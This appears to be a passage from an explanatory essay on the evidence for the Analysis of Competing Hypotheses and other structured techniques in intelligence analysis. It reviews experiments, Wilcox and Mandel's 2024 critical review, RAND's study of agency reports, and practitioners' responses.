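Earlier evidence on ACH was limited and mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a January 2000 paper by Robert Folker of the US Air Force, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had significant advantages. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested ACH in 2008 on 24 people in four conditions. Dhami and colleagues report that it reduced confirmation bias in participants without analytic experience but not in experienced ones, partly because the experienced participants were already less biased.

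Two larger experiments followed in 2020, neither with working analysts. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes's theorem. The 147 Canadian participants judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using one of the techniques. Neither technique improved accuracy. After using ACH, participants gave less coherent probabilities, and averages of their judgments were less accurate. When two items of evidence were perfectly correlated, so that the second added no information, ACH users tended to count both in full. They did this even more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious.

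The failure of the Bayesian method matters for Mandel's objections to ACH because it shows that a method can follow the right rule of inference and still not help the people who use it.

Karvetski and Mandel then tried to address the complaint that these problems were too clear-cut. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was vague, as it often is in intelligence. A background check found one explanation "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants were graded on the Admiralty code. Since there was no correct answer, the researchers tested coherence, meaning whether people's probabilities added up, matched their final choices and followed from their own interpretation of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any of these measures.

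This experiment also tested noise directly, as the critics had asked for in 2018. The six cases formed three pairs, and the second case in each pair had the same evidence with the two explanations swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities. People who used ACH were off from perfect consistency by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for people who didn't (p = .051). The difference is small and its statistical significance is borderline, but it is in the direction the critics predicted, and it gives no support to the idea that a set procedure makes judgments more consistent.

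Other researchers tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the fault it was mainly designed to correct. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they had been trained in ACH, so there was little bias for ACH to remove.

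Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested only the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 university students and staff a problem with the consistency ratings already filled in. Anyone who counted only the supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and anyone who gave weight to the opposing evidence would choose B. With the usual ACH layout, 62 per cent chose A, compared with 67 per cent with plain text. With the matrix turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row, only 39 per cent chose A. The researchers think it is easier to read across one hypothesis at a time. If the result holds up, agencies could improve the matrix at no cost, but they would give up the layout Heuer designed to make analysts compare hypotheses item by item.

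In a second study, they gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets similar problems in the usual layout. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 per cent used only supporting evidence and 15 per cent used only opposing evidence, as ACH recommends. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, as they should have. Only a third of those who used only opposing evidence did so, though that group had only about nine people.

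A more flexible technique may do better. A team that included researchers from Syracuse University built a web tool called TRACE, which supports analysis without imposing an order of steps. They compared it with unaided reasoning and with a technique that had a fixed order of steps, using American graduates recruited online. The participants who used TRACE reasoned best. However, the experiment measured the quality of reasoning, and better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more accurate conclusions. The fixed-order technique was also not quite the same as ACH, because it had no matrix and let people use supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses.

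### The 2024 review and a reader's replies

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found seven articles describing six experiments that tested ACH. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may even harm it, though parts of it might be useful. They advised intelligence organisations not to mandate ACH or training in it. Mandel co-authored four of the seven articles, so the review is not an independent assessment, but the experiments by other researchers didn't find a general benefit either.

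In January 2024 a reader annotated the review on Hypothesis (2024), a public tool for commenting on web pages, and counted intelligence analysts in only three of the six samples: 12 in Lehner's, 50 in Mandel's and seven in Whitesmith's. The evidence against ACH for working analysts therefore comes largely from Mandel's group of British trainees.

The reader accepted that the experiments, taken together, showed no overall benefit, but suggested that decades of teaching Heuer's ideas might already have made analysts wary of confirmation bias, leaving little for ACH to correct. This is possible, and it would fit the Dutch results and the matrices that untrained British analysts drew. But the law students also showed little confirmation bias, and they are unlikely to have learned caution from Heuer.

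Wilcox and Mandel's review included experiments that compared ACH with no technique, but left out those that compared it with other structured techniques. The reader also pointed out that if ACH beats another method, and that method beats unaided reasoning, then ACH probably beats unaided reasoning too. The logic is sound, but the reader doubted that there is good evidence for many of the other techniques.

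The reader also defended using the word "consistent" without defining it. Analysts might intuitively take it to mean that the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than under the others, which is close to what Bayes's theorem requires. The high correlation for usefulness in the British experiment gives this some support, because those analysts noticed which evidence separated the tribes. But 24 of the 25 applied the ratings inconsistently.

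## How intelligence scholars and practitioners responded

Mandel thinks intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques because the techniques seemed sensible, which he considers a poor way to choose a method. He calls this the goodness heuristic, in which people act as though an idea is good because it looks good on reflection. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) objected in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that most ideas that look good fail when tested.

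Favourable reports from users are weak evidence that a technique works. Suppose that one in five sensible-looking techniques improves analysis. Users like 90 per cent of the ones that work, but they also like 60 per cent of the ones that don't, because a tidy procedure feels helpful either way. The chance that a technique works if users like it is then only about 27 per cent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48)), up from 20 per cent.

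Mandel and Tetlock traced the habit to the agencies' reliance on a few admired insiders. Sherman Kent, a historian who became the founding figure of American intelligence analysis, became interested in how probabilities were worded after a policymaker was unsure what "serious possibility" meant in a 1951 estimate about a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. When Kent asked colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what it meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Heuer's interest in alternative explanations grew out of the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom some in the CIA believed to be a plant. Both men had noticed real problems, but neither had advanced training in the science of judgment, and Heuer never ran experiments on ACH.

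Other agencies then copied the techniques to keep up with the most powerful agency. Mandel and Daniel Irwin later added another motive. An agency that trains its analysts in structured techniques can cite the training when asked what it is doing about rigour, whether or not the techniques work.

### Heuer's appeal to common sense

In August 2010, contributors to an online discussion of the International Association for Intelligence Education suggested testing ACH. Heuer replied that common sense was enough to support the claims that assessing the inconsistency of evidence generally improves analysis, and that analysts do better on average if they start with several hypotheses than with the pros and cons of one. He doubted that a good experiment was feasible. If a test didn't copy exactly how agencies use ACH, or should use it, he would be inclined to "ignore it and stick with my common sense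 judgment".

Mandel and Tetlock found this ironic coming from a man who had spent years warning analysts not to trust their intuition. They attributed it to the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more easily in other people than in oneself.

Heuer was right that realism matters. Analysts in an agency may work on a matrix for weeks, argue over it with colleagues and ask for more intelligence to fill the gaps. The British trainees in Mandel's experiment had half a day of training and a problem that fitted on a page, so their results don't rule out a benefit in agency work. But no experiment copies working life exactly, and the words "or should be" make Heuer's condition almost impossible to meet, because a defender can always reply that the participants used ACH wrongly. His first claim was also a general one about how people handle evidence, which researchers can test without recreating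 an agency's working conditions.

According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer pointed out in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or the money to test the techniques systematically, so he was not solely responsible for the lack of testing.

In *The Occasional Maverick of Analytic Tradecraft* (2020), Mandel cited the email again, along with "Cargo Cult Science", physicist Richard Feynman's talk about work that copies the outward forms of science without its self-criticism. The title of Mandel's 2022 chapter, *Intelligence, science, and the ignorance hypothesis*, refers to a more charitable explanation for the agencies' neglect of research, that they don't know about it. Mandel and Irwin observed that few people who teach the techniques seem to have the research background to test them.

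### What Mandel would do instead

In 2024, Mandel and Irwin mainly proposed the kinds of statistical correction that had worked on the British and Canadian judgments, such as averaging several people's estimates and recalibrating forecasts to undo a known bias. American agencies could try these on existing data, because since 2010 they have run an internal prediction market in which analysts trade on the outcomes of events.

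These methods need numbers, preferably from several people who have answered the same question. If only one specialist covers a country and writes that a coup is "unlikely", there is nothing to average. Statistics also cannot supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and overlooked hypotheses were one of Heuer's main concerns.

Mandel and Irwin also proposed helping analysts to sleep, exercise and eat better, and perhaps to take supplements that might sharpen attention or memory. The evidence for these measures comes from other settings, so an agency that adopted them without further research would be using the goodness heuristic again. Mandel and Irwin acknowledged that nobody had tried the measures in intelligence analysis, and they asked for a research programme that would study risks and privacy as well as benefits.

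Mandel has applied the same caution to prediction markets, an alternative to conventional analysis. Stastny and Lehner found that a prediction market did better than intelligence reports, but Mandel argued in a 2019 commentary that the evidence did not yet settle which was better.

### Which techniques have evidence behind them

Markus Denzler, a psychologist at the Federal University of Applied Administrative Sciences in Berlin, agreed that agencies had to stop resisting evidence. He wanted intelligence degrees to include courses in quantitative research methods. But he thought the techniques should be judged separately. He reviewed research on three of them and found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for ACH.

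Mandel and Irwin, on the other hand, used brainstorming as an example of a technique that does harm. The disagreement is partly about what counts as brainstorming. Five people in a room will produce more ideas than one person alone, so researchers compare them with five people who work separately, and count any duplicated idea only once. The people working separately usually produce more ideas. So there is good reason to have analysts write down their ideas alone before they pool them, and much less reason to have them call out ideas in a meeting.

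The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed too. Denzler drew on experiments, some from as early as 1980, in which groups made predictions or decisions. Artner and colleagues cited academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily get people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the explanation they already preferred.

Stephen Coulthart was more favourable to ACH than either Denzler or Mandel. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, the dissertation that preceded his 2017 article on twelve core techniques, he took a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and Irwin disputed the finding on ACH, citing the later experiments, in which it either made no difference or made judgments worse.

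Coulthart's own findings also fit poorly with ACH as Heuer designed it. He concluded that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. This is close to Mandel's objection to the scoring rule. Coulthart's review therefore supports comparing hypotheses carefully more than it supports ranking them by the evidence against them.

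The older evidence for ACH is also weaker than it first appears. Defenders often cite Folker's 2000 experiment, but according to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in one of its two parts and had little effect in the other.

### How often analysts use them

Despite all the training, many analysts don't use the techniques. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and one in three said they never did. Trained analysts were more likely to use them, as were analysts who thought them valuable, though that link was weaker. Time pressure made no detectable difference, which is surprising because almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. Analysts may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit they doubt the techniques, but with only 80 people, the survey could easily have missed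 a modest effect of time pressure.

For RAND's pilot study, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 finished reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community.

| Documents | Number read | Number that showed use of a technique |
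|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| DIA and CIA documents on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it. The RAND team thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

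Ten of the 18 documents in the right-hand column presented alternative scenarios, a technique that researchers have tested far less than ACH. The others used methods such as indicators, an assumptions check or a "what if" exercise. None of the 18 reported using ACH, the technique researchers have tested most. One likely reason is that all 18 dealt mainly with how events might develop, while ACH is better suited to factual questions about the past or present. None of the documents on such factual questions used a structured technique.

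The RAND team judged that the documents with structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments somewhat better. In reports written without a technique, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue. Covering more outcomes helps readers who need to prepare for surprises, but the finding is partly true by definition, since a paper built on alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome. The reviewers also knew which documents used a technique and did not check whether the forecasts came true. They described the results as preliminary and wanted a much larger study. Artner told Michael Ard, a former CIA analyst who directs the intelligence analysis programme at Johns Hopkins University, that the intelligence community did not pay for one.

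For *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022) asked 108 intelligence professionals how strongly they supported the official American analytic standards. They supported all of them, but felt more strongly about the aims of analysis than about the means of achieving them. The survey didn't cover particular techniques, but its results are consistent with the view that the profession wants rigorous analysis and is less attached to any one way of producing it.

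### Is accuracy the right measure?

Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University who has advised the UK Cabinet Office, thinks the critics misunderstand what the techniques are for. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, he argued that their main value is that they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. A commander who can see the assumptions, the gaps and the rejected alternatives can judge how far to rely on an assessment. The agency also has a record of the reasoning to review later, and Gustafson cited Tetlock's own work on how much forecasters benefit from feedback.

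This is a good argument, but it depends on the record showing how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that their own matrix did not support. A commander who saw only the matrix would have been misled about how those analysts reasoned, though a reviewer who also saw the conclusion could at least have spotted the mismatch and asked about it.

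Gustafson still claimed that the techniques have some benefit for accuracy. He wrote that their discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, and suggested that structured analysis may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when France and Germany did not. But the countries also differed in what intelligence they had and how they read Russian intentions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the techniques.

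Ard accepted many of the doubts about whether structured techniques reduce bias, and asked how the techniques might help analysts produce insight, which he considers the main thing intelligence adds for policymakers. He found that practitioners often value the techniques but don't think they can replace expertise and intuition. An expert panel convened by the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab had similar concerns. Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)* includes a warning against simply telling analysts to apply structured techniques with more discipline.

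Expertise is not a safe alternative, though. Mandel and Tetlock pointed out that in Tetlock's earlier research, political experts forecasting within their own field were no more accurate than experts from outside it. An expert may still notice a connection that an outsider would miss, which forecasting accuracy scores wouldn't measure.

Randolph Pherson's closest thing to a reply appeared before the 2018 critique, in the textbook he wrote with Heuer. Tetlock had found that scenarios made predictions less accurate. Pherson and Heuer answered that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures, rather than to predict. But some agencies do both. One CIA assessment in RAND's sample used scenarios to present a most likely outcome and two alternatives. If scenarios distort analysts' sense of what is likely, they could make an assessment like this one less accurate.

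Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, built on an article by the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin and compared three ways to judge a report: whether it met the official standards, whether its judgments were accurate, and whether it affected a decision. Riehle, who spent a career in American intelligence, found problems with all three.

American agencies mostly use the standards. At the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, two graders separately score a report from 0 to 3 on each standard except accuracy, which they leave out because it is so hard to determine. They then agree on a result and pass it to a third grader. A senior DIA official reported in 2010 that the agency's products had steadily improved against the standards, but Riehle asked whether better grades meant better analysis. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci,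 Vercammen and Burgman also questioned whether graders can apply the standards consistently.

In 1951, British officials found out how hard it is to judge accuracy when they reviewed 36 assessments of communist intentions by the Joint Intelligence Committee. They counted 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". But the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, and the reviewers admitted that some judgments had been vague enough to leave a wide margin for error. Warnings are also hard to score. If American analysts had forecast in 1995 that India would test a nuclear weapon, and pressure from Washington had then stopped the test, a simple scoring system would have marked them wrong.

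Accuracy can be measured despite these problems, though it is difficult. Mandel and Barnes could score more than 1,500 Canadian forecasts because the analysts had attached numbers to them. The British reviewers had trouble with vague wording, but analysts can reduce that problem by writing clearer forecasts, so it isn't a reason to stop checking accuracy.

The standards may also be linked to accuracy. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examined 105 assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during their qualification training between 2018 and 2023. Each was scored for rigour on an American rating scale, and the scores were compared with the outcomes. More rigorous assessments were more likely to predict events correctly, but rigour was only weakly related to how precise the probabilities were. Assessments that put the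 chances at fifty-fifty were less rigorous than successful predictions. The study can't show that rigour caused the success, since a capable trainee may both follow the standards and forecast well. It also measured rigour in general, and an analyst can be rigorous without using a structured technique.

### Is an untested technique better than none?

Mandel and Tetlock rejected the assumption, common among defenders of the techniques, that the alternative is unexamined intuition. They thought analysts deliberate without being told to. In the British experiment, 14 of the 25 people in the control group drew up a matrix of their own accord. An agency that imposes a technique may therefore be replacing a reasonable method with a worse one. Mandel and Tetlock also worried that a technique might interrupt good thinking, give analysts unwarranted confidence, or persuade managers that they had dealt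 with the problem of bias. Heuer, however, had observed that regular users of ACH became less sure of their conclusions.

Artner and colleagues gave some weight to agencies' experience with the techniques, reasoning that agencies would not have spent so much time and money on them unless the results had generally seemed good. The critics' account of how the techniques spread weakens this inference, because agencies that were copying a prestigious peer or protecting themselves from blame would have spent the money anyway.

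It seems fair to ask for more evidence when a technique takes more resources or is harder to refuse. An analyst who spends an hour questioning assumptions with a colleague risks little if it doesn't help. An agency that makes every new analyst learn ACH spends a lot of training time on it, and has the money and staff to find out whether the training works. The critics' alternatives need evidence too. Averaging and recalibration have done well in forecasting tournaments, but agencies still need to test how well they work for analysts writing reports to a deadline.

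Mandel counts the intelligence scholar Marrin among those who had already called for more scientific testing of analytic methods. Some practitioners would rather combine structured techniques with forecasting than choose between them. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND paper published in May, recommended adding forecasting methods to scenario planning, red-team analysis and other structured techniques. Analysts would write precise questions about the future and express their uncertainty as probabilities. RAND presented this as a supplement to established tradecraft, which should make it easier for agencies to accept. The paper doesn't test the proposal, but analysts who adopted it would produce forecasts that could be scored for accuracy.
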